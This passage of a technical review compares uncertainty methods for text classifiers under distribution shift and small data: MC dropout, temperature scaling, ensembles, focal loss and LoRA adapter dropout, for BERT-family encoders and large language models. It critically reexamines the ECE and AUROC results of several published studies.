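Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) ran the largest comparison of this kind in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*. They compared 120 classification pipelines that differed in encoder, model size, training loss and uncertainty method. The encoders were BERT, XLNet, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in a base and a large version. The three domain shifts were from IMDb film reviews to Yelp restaurant reviews, from MNLI to SNLI, and from SWAG to HellaSWAG. They trained with six random seeds and computed ECE with ten bins.

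Calibration got worse on the new source for all five encoders. XLNet's ECE rose the most, while ELECTRA had the lowest or nearly the lowest ECE for every task, on both familiar and shifted data. ELECTRA also made the fewest errors and was best at giving its errors lower confidence than its correct predictions. Larger versions were usually slightly worse calibrated on familiar data and better on shifted data, as Dan and Roth had found. For commonsense reasoning, however, the larger versions were better calibrated on familiar data too.

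They then added four uncertainty methods, one at a time, to ordinary softmax confidence:

1. Temperature scaling reduced ECE the most.
2. MC dropout, with ten passes at each encoder's default dropout rate, came second.
3. An ensemble of five fine-tuned models came third, although it did reduce the number of errors.
4. Last-layer SVI, with 50 passes, made calibration worse.

The reductions were generally larger on shifted data than on familiar data. The ranking of the methods is nearly the reverse of their ranking on images in the 2019 benchmark, where full dropout and ensembles had lower median errors than temperature scaling.

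Hossain and colleagues also found that temperature scaling did better than MC dropout for BERT on familiar data, and their order for the other methods was much the same. Averaged over their three tasks, an ensemble of five had the same ECE as MC dropout (0.089), and last-layer variational inference did worse than softmax confidence (0.117 against 0.107).

Xiao and colleagues also compared training losses on BERT and preferred focal loss. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, focal loss replaces the usual $-\ln p$ with

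$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\ln p$$

The focal loss experiments set $\gamma$ to 3, or to 5 when $p$ was below 0.2. At $p = 0.9$, the extra factor is 0.001, so training barely pushes the probability any closer to 1. Focal loss had a competitively low ECE on both familiar and shifted data, so it may avoid some of the drawbacks of label smoothing. Like label smoothing, it adds no computation at prediction time.

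### Members with the same starting point

Like Seligmann and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues suspect that their ensembles did poorly because all the members started from the same pretrained weights. A simple calculation shows how this could matter. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a prediction across models that differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and let $\rho$ be the share of it that comes from pretraining. Models fine-tuned from a single pretrained encoder then vary only by

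$$\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

If $\rho$ is 0.9, the variance among the members is a tenth of the full variance. The members will mostly agree, even when they are wrong, and averaging them will barely lower the confidence.

Two studies indicate that pretraining accounts for much of the variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random seeds. After fine-tuning, the models differed greatly in how well they handled data unlike the fine-tuning set. The study also fine-tuned seven of these models with fourteen seeds each. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually had a much smaller effect than changing the pretraining seed.

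*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. On unfamiliar data, reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed considerably more than those with the same pretraining seed. The study concludes that ensembles built only by fine-tuning are not diverse enough.

Ensembles can still be useful when their members share a pretrained starting point. Vazhentsev and colleagues' ELECTRA ensembles were much better than softmax confidence at ranking errors on familiar text. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), three classifiers on a shared BERT backbone raised the AUROC for telling familiar film-review sentences from other texts from 70% to 75%, while MC dropout reached 72%. ECE on the familiar sentences was 0.05 for both a single pass and MC dropout and 0.04 for the ensemble, too small a difference to mean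 much with 872 test sentences. The other texts also included opinions from new domains, which a classifier may label correctly, so a method can raise its AUROC partly by being uncertain about correct predictions.

The shared start also cannot explain why temperature scaling beat MC dropout, because MC dropout uses only one trained network, as it did in 2019.

### Dropout rates and initial overconfidence

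A low dropout rate is a more plausible explanation for MC dropout's poor results, because the usual default of about 10% may produce too little disagreement between passes. However, when Hossain and colleagues tried higher rates at test time, average ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.116. A higher rate set during fine-tuning might work better, since the network would adapt to it.

A better explanation may be how overconfident the models were before scaling. Temperature scaling helps under shift when the model is already overconfident on in-domain data. In Desai and Durrett's experiment, BERT's fitted temperature on SWAG was close to 1, and scaling did not help on HellaSWAG. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned for up to five epochs, and long training tends to push probabilities towards 1, so their models may have been more overconfident. They do not report the fitted temperatures, so this explanation cannot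 be checked from their paper.

Their comparison also reports results for each method on its own, although an engineer can fit a temperature to the averaged output of an ensemble or of several dropout passes. Hossain and colleagues did this with UAT-Lite, their variant of MC dropout. On familiar data, the combination had an average ECE of 0.038, no better than temperature scaling alone.

### Whether film reviews to restaurant reviews is much of a shift

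Xiao and colleagues' results may also differ from the 2019 benchmark's because their shifts were milder. In the benchmark, ensembles outperformed the other methods mainly when the images were badly distorted. Restaurant reviews still have much in common with other reviews, and phrases such as "a waste of money" mean the same in both domains.

A model trained on IMDb can even be more accurate on Yelp. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), a small language model trained on IMDb reached 89.1% accuracy on IMDb and 91.0% on Yelp. *DeepLens* (2023) found a drop instead. Its BERT model, trained for only one epoch, reached 93.5% on IMDb but 89% on a sample that was about half Yelp. This implies roughly 85% on the Yelp reviews if its accuracy on the others was still 93.5%.

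Desai and Durrett avoided sentiment analysis for this reason and chose tasks on which they expected accuracy to fall substantially. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) criticize the field as a whole, saying that the shifts used in earlier work "commonly lack adequate challenges". Their benchmark, BOSS, covers 5 tasks and 20 datasets. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a dataset qualifies for BOSS if its texts differ in meaning from the training data and a baseline model does significantly worse on it.

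The shift from MNLI to SNLI is also fairly mild. BERT lost 17 points of accuracy when Desai and Durrett trained it on SNLI's image captions and tested it on MNLI's many genres. In the opposite direction, which Xiao and colleagues also used, Hossain and colleagues' BERT model lost only three or four points. Some shifts are largely nominal. On the "mismatched" part of MNLI, which contains genres absent from the training data, the same model's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.6% and its ECE fell from 0.081 to 0.056.

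A shift can still do harm when accuracy drops only slightly. BERT lost less than three points of accuracy between Quora questions and tweets, but its ECE tripled. A benchmark that accepts only datasets with a clear drop in accuracy would miss this kind of failure. It is especially a problem for a moderator, who may check a few hundred recent comments, find accuracy almost unchanged, and conclude that the old confidence threshold is still safe.

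Moving from IMDb to Yelp is therefore a reasonable test of calibration under a mild shift, but it provides little evidence about severe ones. Xiao and colleagues base their ranking under severe shift on HellaSWAG alone, and they acknowledge that they did not study how the degree of shift affects the results.

### Harder shifts

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) shows that performance can depend heavily on how similar the training and test domains are. BERT predicted Amazon star ratings well when it was trained and tested on different categories of clothing (women's, men's and baby), but struggled when it was trained on baby clothing and tested on music.

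Hossain and colleagues measured calibration on two milder datasets and two much harder ones, HANS and ANLI. HANS contains sentence pairs that share many words, but one sentence often does not follow from the other. ANLI contains examples that people wrote to fool existing models.

| Test data | Accuracy (%) | ECE, softmax confidence | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
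| SNLI | 68.1 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.033 |
| IMDb | 82.8 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 0.096 |
| HANS | 48.1 | 0.309 | 0.228 | 0.251 |
| ANLI | 31.1 | 0.421 | 0.341 | 0.392 |

Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than MC dropout on all four datasets, so mild shifts cannot be the whole reason it did better on text. But on HANS and ANLI the choice hardly matters, because every method was far too confident. Adding a temperature to UAT-Lite lowered its ECE on HANS to 0.191, but on the other three datasets the combination was slightly worse than temperature scaling alone. Hossain and colleagues did not run their ensemble on these datasets, so they did not test whether the advantage ensembles had under severe shift in 2019 holds here.

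On ANLI, high-confidence predictions were less accurate than average. The model gave 656 of the 3,200 examples a softmax confidence of at least 0.9, and 27% of those predictions were right, compared with 31% of all predictions. With MC dropout, 466 examples passed the same threshold and 24% were right. ANLI is an extreme case because its writers were looking for confident mistakes, but a moderator faces a similar problem when users learn which wording gets past the filter.

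### When dropout raises confidence

Xiao and colleagues found that on HellaSWAG, MC dropout made fewer errors than a single pass but usually became overconfident, which raised its ECE. They attribute both effects to sharper probabilities. Averaging usually lowers confidence instead.

Sharper probabilities alone cannot reduce errors, because sharpening leaves the most probable answer in place. Averaging must have changed some of the answers. It also cannot have done the sharpening, assuming that Xiao and colleagues averaged probabilities, because the highest averaged probability is never above the average of the highest probabilities in the single passes:

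$$\max_k \bar p_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_k p_k^{(t)}$$

The single passes must therefore have been more confident than the ordinary pass with dropout off.

Random noise can produce some of this. Suppose the ordinary pass gives all four continuations of a sentence a probability of 0.25. With dropout on, noise raises the probability of a different continuation in each pass, so every pass looks more confident than it should. These differences would cancel out over thousands of passes, but not completely over ten. If each probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 between passes, the highest of the four averages will typically be about 0.29. Near-ties should be common on HellaSWAG, where BERT got only about a third of the answers right, and rare on film reviews.

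Four extra points would not account for a large rise in ECE. Dropout can also change the typical size of the logits, as it seems to have done in the CNN that became more confident on Reuters stories. The program may also have averaged the logits before applying the softmax, as UAT-Lite does, which removes much of the softening. For the earlier comment on which two passes disagreed, this would give a confidence of 0.84 instead of 0.60. An engineer who uses MC dropout should check whether the software averages logits or probabilities.

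### Emotion classifiers in 2026

Fine-tuned encoders can still perform worse when the source of the texts changes. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two multilingual encoders to label social-media posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear. Using ten datasets, they tested each model on the dataset it was fine-tuned on and on the others. They compared these models with systems that had no training on labelled examples of the task. The best three of these systems scored on average about one macro F1 point below an encoder fine-tuned on the same dataset it was tested on, but 8 to 15 points above encoders fine-tuned on a different one.

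Some of these shifts involve a new language as well as a new platform. The datasets also follow different annotation guidelines, so one group of raters may call a post angry when another would call it sad. Piccolo and colleagues did not test MC dropout, but extra dropout passes could not reveal such a difference, because nothing in the post has changed. The remedy would be to label a sample of posts under the new guidelines, which would also be enough to fit a new temperature.

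## Little training data and new languages

Labelled text is scarce for most languages and for many specialised tasks. A classifier trained on a few thousand examples should have more epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, than one trained on a million. If disagreement between dropout passes reflects that uncertainty, MC dropout should have its largest advantage over softmax confidence on small datasets.

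### Eight models in three languages

In *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) trained eight models on English, Danish and Finnish text and cut each training set to several sizes.

| Language and task | Training examples | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|
| English, sorting voice commands by intent | 10,000, 12,500 or 15,000 | 1,000 commands that fit none of the intents |
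| Danish, marking names in news stories | 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 | 109 tweets |
| Finnish, tagging parts of speech | 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 | 2,122 sentences from hospital records, forums, tweets and poetry |

The unfamiliar English commands are OOD inputs. The Danish and Finnish tests are cases of dataset shift, because tweets still contain names and poems still contain nouns and verbs.

Five of the models were LSTMs trained from scratch, including a plain one, an ensemble of ten and one with MC dropout. The other three started from a BERT model pretrained in the language of the dataset. One used full dropout with ten passes, and another had a Gaussian process as its output layer. The third, DDU BERT, followed the single-pass method of Mukhoti and colleagues. Ulmer and colleagues did not include an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, so DDU BERT is the closest comparison for full dropout.

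They judged uncertainty in two ways. AUROC measured how well it separated familiar from unfamiliar text, and Kendall's $\tau$ measured how well it followed the model's loss. To compute $\tau$, take every pair of examples and count the pairs that uncertainty and loss put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$). Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no relation. At 0.5, three quarters of the pairs are in the same order. Loss is high for wrong predictions but also for correct ones made with low confidence, so $\tau$ is related to the ranking of errors but not identical to it.

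### English intents

The LSTM ensemble performed best in English, classifying 81% of familiar commands correctly and separating them from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 92%. The plain LSTM and DDU BERT both reached 79% accuracy and an AUROC of 88%.

BERT with full dropout had an AUROC of 80%, but it classified only 45% of familiar commands correctly, with a standard deviation of 16 points between training runs. Training evidently went wrong, so the result is poor evidence about MC dropout. This model also got worse at both classifying commands and spotting unfamiliar ones as the training set grew, while the others hardly changed. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that it overfitted and that 10,000 examples were already enough for the other models. We can therefore learn little about small datasets from the English experiment.

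### Danish and Finnish tagging

The next table gives $\tau$ for single tokens, using the largest training set for each language. Each figure is the best result among several uncertainty scores for that model.

| Model | Danish news | Danish tweets | Finnish, familiar | Finnish, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LSTM ensemble | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LSTM with MC dropout | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
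| BERT with full dropout | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| DDU BERT | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

MC dropout did worse than the nearest single-pass model in every column, even though its ten passes allowed extra scores such as mutual information. Plain softmax confidence was always the best score for DDU BERT. The comparison is confounded because each model had its own tuned settings, and the LSTM with MC dropout failed to learn the Finnish task, tagging only 27% of words correctly. Still, these results give no evidence that dropout passes are especially useful when data are scarce.

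Ulmer and colleagues conclude that pretrained models give better uncertainty estimates on familiar text, but that LSTMs are more reliable on unfamiliar text. The Danish results fit this conclusion, since moving to tweets more than halved $\tau$ for DDU BERT and for BERT with full dropout but barely changed it for the LSTMs. In Finnish, however, the plain LSTM and DDU BERT both lost about a third of their $\tau$, and DDU BERT still had the highest value on shifted text, which does not fit the conclusion.

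Some of the Danish LSTMs were also poor at finding names. Most words in a news story are not names, so a model that marks almost none can still be right on 93% of words. One LSTM that learned a distribution over its weights performed about this way. Its macro F1 was 0.07, which made it useless for finding names, but it had the highest $\tau$ of all on tweets, 0.55.

When Ulmer and colleagues averaged uncertainty over whole sentences, it correlated negatively with loss for most models in both languages. Taken at face value, this means that sentences with higher uncertainty tended to have lower loss. Ulmer and colleagues interpret the negative sign as meaning the opposite, so the sentence-level results are hard to use.

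### Worse uncertainty with more data

On Danish tweets, DDU BERT's uncertainty followed its loss more closely when the model was trained on 1,000 sentences than on 2,000 or 4,000. Ulmer and colleagues call this paradoxical and speculate that fine-tuning on more data makes a pretrained model lose features that would otherwise have raised its uncertainty.

Another of their Danish results counts against this explanation. With more training data, both DDU BERT and BERT with full dropout became better at telling tweets from news. If the models had forgotten what makes tweets unusual, they should have become worse at this. Extra data improved one measure of uncertainty and worsened another, so whether it appears to hurt depends on which measure a study reports.

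In this design, the amount of data and the repetition of each sentence also change together. Every model trained for the same number of steps regardless of training set size, so each sentence in the 1,000-sentence set came up about four times as often as each sentence in the 4,000-sentence set. The test set is small, with 109 tweets. In Finnish, where the training sets were larger, AUROC stayed about the same at every size, and DDU BERT's token-level $\tau$ improved with more data. The harmful effect is therefore mainly a finding about Danish name tagging, and it is not a reason to label fewer examples, since the Danish BERT models also tagged names better with more data.

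### How much of the uncertainty comes from the data

Ulmer and colleagues also split the uncertainty of the sampling models into epistemic and aleatoric parts, using predictive entropy for the total and mutual information for the epistemic part. On the Finnish sentences they plotted, mutual information was low for nearly every word, so most of the total was aleatoric. Entropy rose on word fragments and fell on punctuation. The aleatoric part seemed higher for nouns and pronouns, perhaps because many different ones could fill the same place in a sentence.

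This evidence consists of graphs for a few sentences. Mutual information may be low because the model has learned enough for its predictions to be stable, or because the dropout passes agree even where it has learned too little. The second explanation is plausible because the spread of dropout predictions does not reliably shrink as data accumulate or grow where data are missing. In either case, passes that mostly agree add little to a single pass.

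### Sentence difficulty with multilingual BERT

In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) ran the direct comparison missing from the earlier study. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT to classify sentences as simple or complex, a task useful to people who write for children or language learners. The training data came from ReadMe++, a collection graded on the European scale for language learners. Levels up to B1 counted as simple, and C1 and C2 as complex. The collection has 6,215 such examples in five languages, ranging from 965 in Hindi to 1,744 in English.

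The study compared softmax confidence with several scores from 20 dropout passes and with detectors based on distance from the training data. "Averaged MC dropout" below means the highest class probability after averaging the passes. Training and the dropout passes both used a 30% dropout rate, three times BERT's default. The passes took far longer than last-layer dropout would, which suggests that dropout was active throughout the network.

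The first shifted test set has sentences from Wikipedia and from Vikidia, a similar encyclopedia for children, in Catalan, English, French, Italian and Spanish. The second, Simplext, has 334 sentences from Spanish news articles and simplified versions of them. Macro F1 fell from 0.83 on ReadMe++ to 0.68 on the encyclopedias and 0.67 on Simplext.

New languages do not seem to be the main reason for the drop in macro F1. English and French were in the training data, yet their scores fell from 0.86 to about 0.72 for English and 0.66 for French. Spanish, which was not in the training data, reached 0.69. The labels also changed meaning. ReadMe++ grades each text by its difficulty, whereas a Vikidia sentence is labelled simple because it comes from Vikidia, even if it is hard.

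### Abstaining on familiar sentences

On ReadMe++, leaving out the 10% of sentences with the lowest softmax confidence raised macro F1 from 0.81 to 0.85, though the paper's table of results gives the starting score as 0.83. The appendix gives the gain for each language.

| Language | Labelled examples | Gain with softmax confidence | Gain with averaged MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,744 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
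| Arabic | 1,299 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| French | 1,177 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Russian | 1,030 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Hindi | 965 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Both methods gain 3.1 points on average, and the difference between them in each language is no larger than the variation between the five cross-validation folds. Softmax confidence leads in the two languages with the most examples, and averaged MC dropout leads in the two with the fewest, as one would expect if sampling helped when data are scarce, but five languages are too few to establish a trend.

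The paper's abstract is more favourable to MC dropout than these results. In it, Khallaf and Sharoff credit dropout methods with consistently strong performance across all languages, including better calibration and better separation of right from wrong predictions. In the results section, they say they were surprised that softmax confidence was strong on nearly every measure. They find a clear advantage for averaged MC dropout on only one measure, the macro F1 after dropping the least certain 5%.

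The appendix supports the results section. On English, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 70% for ranking errors, compared with 65% for averaged MC dropout. On Arabic, French and Russian, softmax confidence scored one or two points higher. ECE was 0.15 for softmax confidence and 0.16 for averaged MC dropout on both Arabic and English. Two other dropout scores, variance and mutual information, had a lower ECE in several languages, but this is weak evidence about calibration, as explained below.

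### Abstaining after a change of source

Averaged MC dropout has an advantage on the shifted data. The table gives the gain in macro F1 from leaving out the least certain 5% or 15% of sentences.

| Test set | Softmax, 5% | Averaged MC dropout, 5% | Softmax, 15% | Averaged MC dropout, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan encyclopedias | −0.9 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| English encyclopedias | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
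| French encyclopedias | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Spanish encyclopedias | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Simplext (Spanish news) | −1.8 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 2.8 |

Averaged MC dropout gained more on every set, by 1.2 points on average at 5% and 1.8 at 15%. At 10%, its lead was 2.5 points on Catalan, 1.9 on English, 1.0 on French and 0.4 on Spanish. The French result is the most reliable, because that test set has over 82,000 sentences and the lead is several times the variation between folds. On Simplext, the gains at 15% had standard deviations of about six points, so its figures are weak evidence.

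Gains are negative when the classifier made proportionally fewer mistakes on the rejected sentences than on the whole set. On Catalan, it misclassified about 36% of all sentences, but only 32% of the 5% it was least sure of by softmax confidence, so rejecting sentences at random would have worked slightly better. Of the sentences rejected by averaged MC dropout, it had misclassified 52%. On English, the classifier's overall error rate was about 27%, compared with 36% on the sentences rejected by softmax confidence and 54% on those rejected by averaged MC dropout.

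Khallaf and Sharoff sometimes describe the percentage of rejected sentences that were misclassified as the percentage of errors caught, which would be far more impressive. They write that rejecting 1% of familiar sentences captures 58% of errors. About 18% of sentences were misclassified, so 1% of the sentences can contain at most an eighteenth of the errors, and the 58% must be the share of rejected sentences that were wrong.

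Temperature scaling could not have produced the gains under shift, since the task has only two classes. The result is therefore the best evidence so far that dropout passes can be worth running on a fine-tuned encoder when the source of the text changes. It conflicts with the ranking tests of Hossain and colleagues, in which MC dropout beat softmax confidence on only one of four shifted datasets. Their BERT was trained with lower dropout rates. Training at 30% may make the disagreement between passes more useful, but neither study tested this.

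The 20 passes of MC dropout took about 21.1 seconds per fold, 13 times as long as the 1.6 seconds for a single pass. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text lies from the training data, took 5.8 seconds. Khallaf and Sharoff call Mahalanobis distance the most reliable choice overall on familiar data, but under shift, at 10% rejection, it raised F1 by only 0.1 points on the English encyclopedias and lowered F1 by 2.6 points on Simplext. The paper's detailed calibration results cover only ReadMe++, so its evidence for MC dropout under shift concerns ranking and not calibration.

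### When the measures disagree

In Khallaf and Sharoff's study, which uncertainty score does best often depends on the measure. Mahalanobis distance did best on one kind of test and averaged MC dropout on another. On the English part of ReadMe++, they compare ten uncertainty scores on ten measures, and seven different scores come first on at least one. Softmax confidence is best on AUPR, averaged MC dropout on the F1 of the most confident predictions, and mutual information on ECE. Many of the differences are too small to be significant, so the choice of measure can easily change the ranking.

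They measured the disagreement with Kendall's $\tau$, this time asking whether two measures put the uncertainty scores in the same order.

| Pair of measures | Arabic | English | French | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC and AUPR | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| AUROC and normalised risk-coverage area | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| AUROC and F1 after rejecting 5% | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
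| AUROC and ECE | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| ECE and F1 after rejecting 5% | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

Lower ECE is better, so complete agreement with ECE would give −1 in the last two rows, but the actual values are close to zero. Calibration is therefore almost useless for predicting which score ranks errors best. Even AUROC only weakly predicts the F1 after rejecting 5% of sentences, probably because AUROC measures the whole ranking, while this F1 depends on which sentences are ranked least certain.

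One calibration measure, the calibration slope, did correlate with AUROC, with coefficients between 0.31 and 0.59. It is the slope of a line fitted to predict correctness from confidence. The line rises only if correct predictions tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so the slope partly measures ranking.

*Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) gives a general reason for the disagreement. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores also preserves the ranking, so infinitely many sets of scores share the same ranking, but only one set is perfectly calibrated. In the image experiments of *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), temperature scaling lowered ECE without improving abstention, whereas deep ensembles improved both because they changed the ranking of the images.

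Calibration measures can also mislead when the score is not a probability. To compute ECE for distances and variances, Khallaf and Sharoff rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted it from 1. The resulting "confidence" can match the classifier's accuracy on average by accident. On English, local outlier factor, which looks for texts in sparsely populated regions of the training data, had a better ECE than softmax confidence (0.10 against 0.15) but a worse AUROC (55%, barely better than guessing, against 70%).

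Which method ranks first can also depend on whether higher or lower values of a measure are taken as better. Khallaf and Sharoff treat a lower area under the risk-coverage curve as better, and on English they rank isolation forest, another outlier detector, first at 0.81, ahead of softmax confidence at 0.92. Neither value can be an area under a risk curve. The classifier got about 11% of the texts wrong, and even if it had been most confident about exactly those texts, the area would be only about 0.34. The values look like areas under an accuracy curve, for which higher is better. If so, isolation forest was the worst of the ten scores on this measure.

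The English experiment of Ulmer and colleagues shows a clear case of good ranking with poor calibration. Their plain LSTM and DDU BERT separated familiar from unfamiliar commands equally well. But it took an average of 144 intents to cover 95% of the LSTM's probability for a command, and fewer than two for DDU BERT. The LSTM spread its probability almost evenly over all the intents, even though its top choice was right 79% of the time. DDU BERT concentrated its probability on too few intents. The sets covering 95% of its probability contained the right intent only 82% of the time, even though its adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE with equally full bins, was 0.00.

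The same separation appears in larger models. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation between ECE and AUROC was generally low and sometimes near zero. Accuracy can't replace either measure. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), the most accurate of four baseline methods had an accuracy of 76.7%, but its entropy ranked its errors with an AUROC of only 58%.

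This accounts for part of the conflict between studies of MC dropout. Xiao and colleagues ranked methods mainly by ECE, which temperature scaling directly improves. In a study of two-class ranking, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the texts, so MC dropout only has to outperform uncorrected softmax confidence. Someone who sends a fixed share of texts to reviewers should compare methods by the accuracy or F1 that remains at that share. Someone with a fixed confidence threshold also needs calibration results. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), 81 of 146 surveyed papers that test uncertainty against correctness report only ranking measures.

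## When the classifier is a large language model

The encoders in earlier sections have an output layer with one logit per class. A large language model can classify without such a layer by predicting the next token. The prompt lists the classes, for example "A: acceptable" and "B: toxic", then gives the comment and ends just before the answer. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the program keeps only those for the label tokens, here "A" and "B".

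### Label tokens and classification heads

If $z_{t_k}$ is the logit of the token that stands for class $k$, the label-token probabilities are

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_{t_k}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_{t_j}}}$$

Softmax confidence is the largest of the label probabilities. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) uses single-token labels, such as A or 1, and ends the prompt with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:", so the score comes from a single prediction step.

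This formula ignores every token that isn't a label. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.03, "B" 0.01 and other tokens the remaining 0.96, perhaps because a refusal was likely. The confidence in "A" is still 0.75. An engineer can catch such cases by also recording the total probability of the labels, which is 0.04 in this example.

Alternatively, the engineer can replace the vocabulary layer with a new layer of $K$ outputs, called a classification head, and train it on labelled examples. Softmax confidence then means the same as it does for BERT. Unlike label tokens, a new head can't be used before fine-tuning, because its weights start out random. When fine-tuned to raise the probability of the correct label, both versions minimise the same kind of loss and can become overconfident in the same way.

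### Why MC dropout fits poorly

MC dropout needs a network trained with dropout, but many large language models, including Meta's Llama models, are pretrained without it. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a way to add dropout afterwards, by inserting a dropout layer just before the layer that predicts the next token, but this kind of last-layer dropout did little for BERT.

Repeated passes also take more computation, because a model with 7 billion weights has about 80 times as many weights as the layers of the standard BERT model. Users of a hosted model cannot switch on dropout, and *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) notes that many proprietary models don't provide token probabilities either.

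The usual substitute is dropout in a small adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. In the common implementation, dropout applies only to the input of the adapter. The variance of the layer's outputs then follows the same formula as for last-layer dropout, with $BA$ in place of the final layer's weights. The formula doesn't include the pretrained weights, so adapter dropout treats them as certain. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so all passes are identical at first. They can differ later only as far as fine-tuning has changed the model. Adapter dropout doesn't save computing time, because every pass still runs the whole network.

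### Adapter dropout against one pass

In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), Yang, Robeyns and colleagues compared adapter dropout with a single pass on Llama 2 7B. They used six datasets with fixed answers: two sizes of Winogrande (choosing which of two names fits a gap in a sentence), ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage). To test both methods under dataset shift, they fine-tuned the model on OpenBookQA and tested it on the two ARC sets and on harder questions about computing, engineering, law and health.

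*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on the same model, with university chemistry and physics as the harder shift. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used the same tests as *BLoB* on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The first two studies used a dropout rate of 10%, ten passes and ensembles of three adapters. The table averages their published results over the test sets.

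| Study | Test data | Accuracy, one pass (%) | ECE, one pass | ECE, adapter dropout | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Familiar | 76.1 | 0.198 | 0.188 | 0.152 |
| Yang and colleagues | Shifted | 52.4 | 0.300 | 0.295 | 0.263 |
| Wang and colleagues | Familiar | 77.7 | 0.181 | 0.173 | 0.193 |
| Wang and colleagues | Shifted | 52.7 | 0.225 | 0.206 | 0.109 |
| Zhang, Ren and colleagues | Familiar | 85.1 | 0.121 | 0.112 | 0.102 |
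| Zhang, Ren and colleagues | Shifted | 64.1 | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.161 |

Adapter dropout lowered ECE in every row, but by only about 0.01 on familiar data, so the models remained badly overconfident. It changed average accuracy on familiar data by at most 0.6 points.

The larger gains under shift are less impressive than they look. In the 2026 study, more than half of the improvement came from the physics questions, where accuracy rose from 42.4% to 46.5%, or about four more correct answers on a test of about 100 questions. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell by only about one point, from 81% to 80%. In Wang and colleagues' results, a single pass through a model trained with slight weight decay had an ECE of 0.207 under shift, within 0.001 of the ECE from ten dropout passes.

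Ensembles helped more under distribution shift, although their members shared pretrained weights. On familiar data, Wang and colleagues found no benefit, perhaps because they averaged the members' logits instead of probabilities.

Temperature scaling calibrated the model far better than adapter dropout did, and it needed only one pass. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues held back 20% of the training data to fit the temperature. Average ECE on familiar data was 0.180 for a single unscaled pass, 0.173 for adapter dropout and 0.064 after temperature scaling.

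They also report that MC dropout did much better on RoBERTa-base than on Llama. RoBERTa has dropout layers throughout, so its outputs may have varied more between passes than they would with dropout only in an adapter.

### Model size and the amount of training data

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They used a 10% dropout rate, ten passes and ensembles of ten adapters. The table shows their results on ARC-Challenge. BLoB, the method Wang and colleagues introduced, learns a distribution over the adapter's weights.

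| Weights (billions) | Accuracy, one pass (%) | ECE, one pass | ECE, adapter dropout | ECE, ensemble | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60.1 | 0.363 | 0.348 | 0.245 | 0.084 | 0.045 |
| 1.7 | 78.0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 88.7 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 91.2 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
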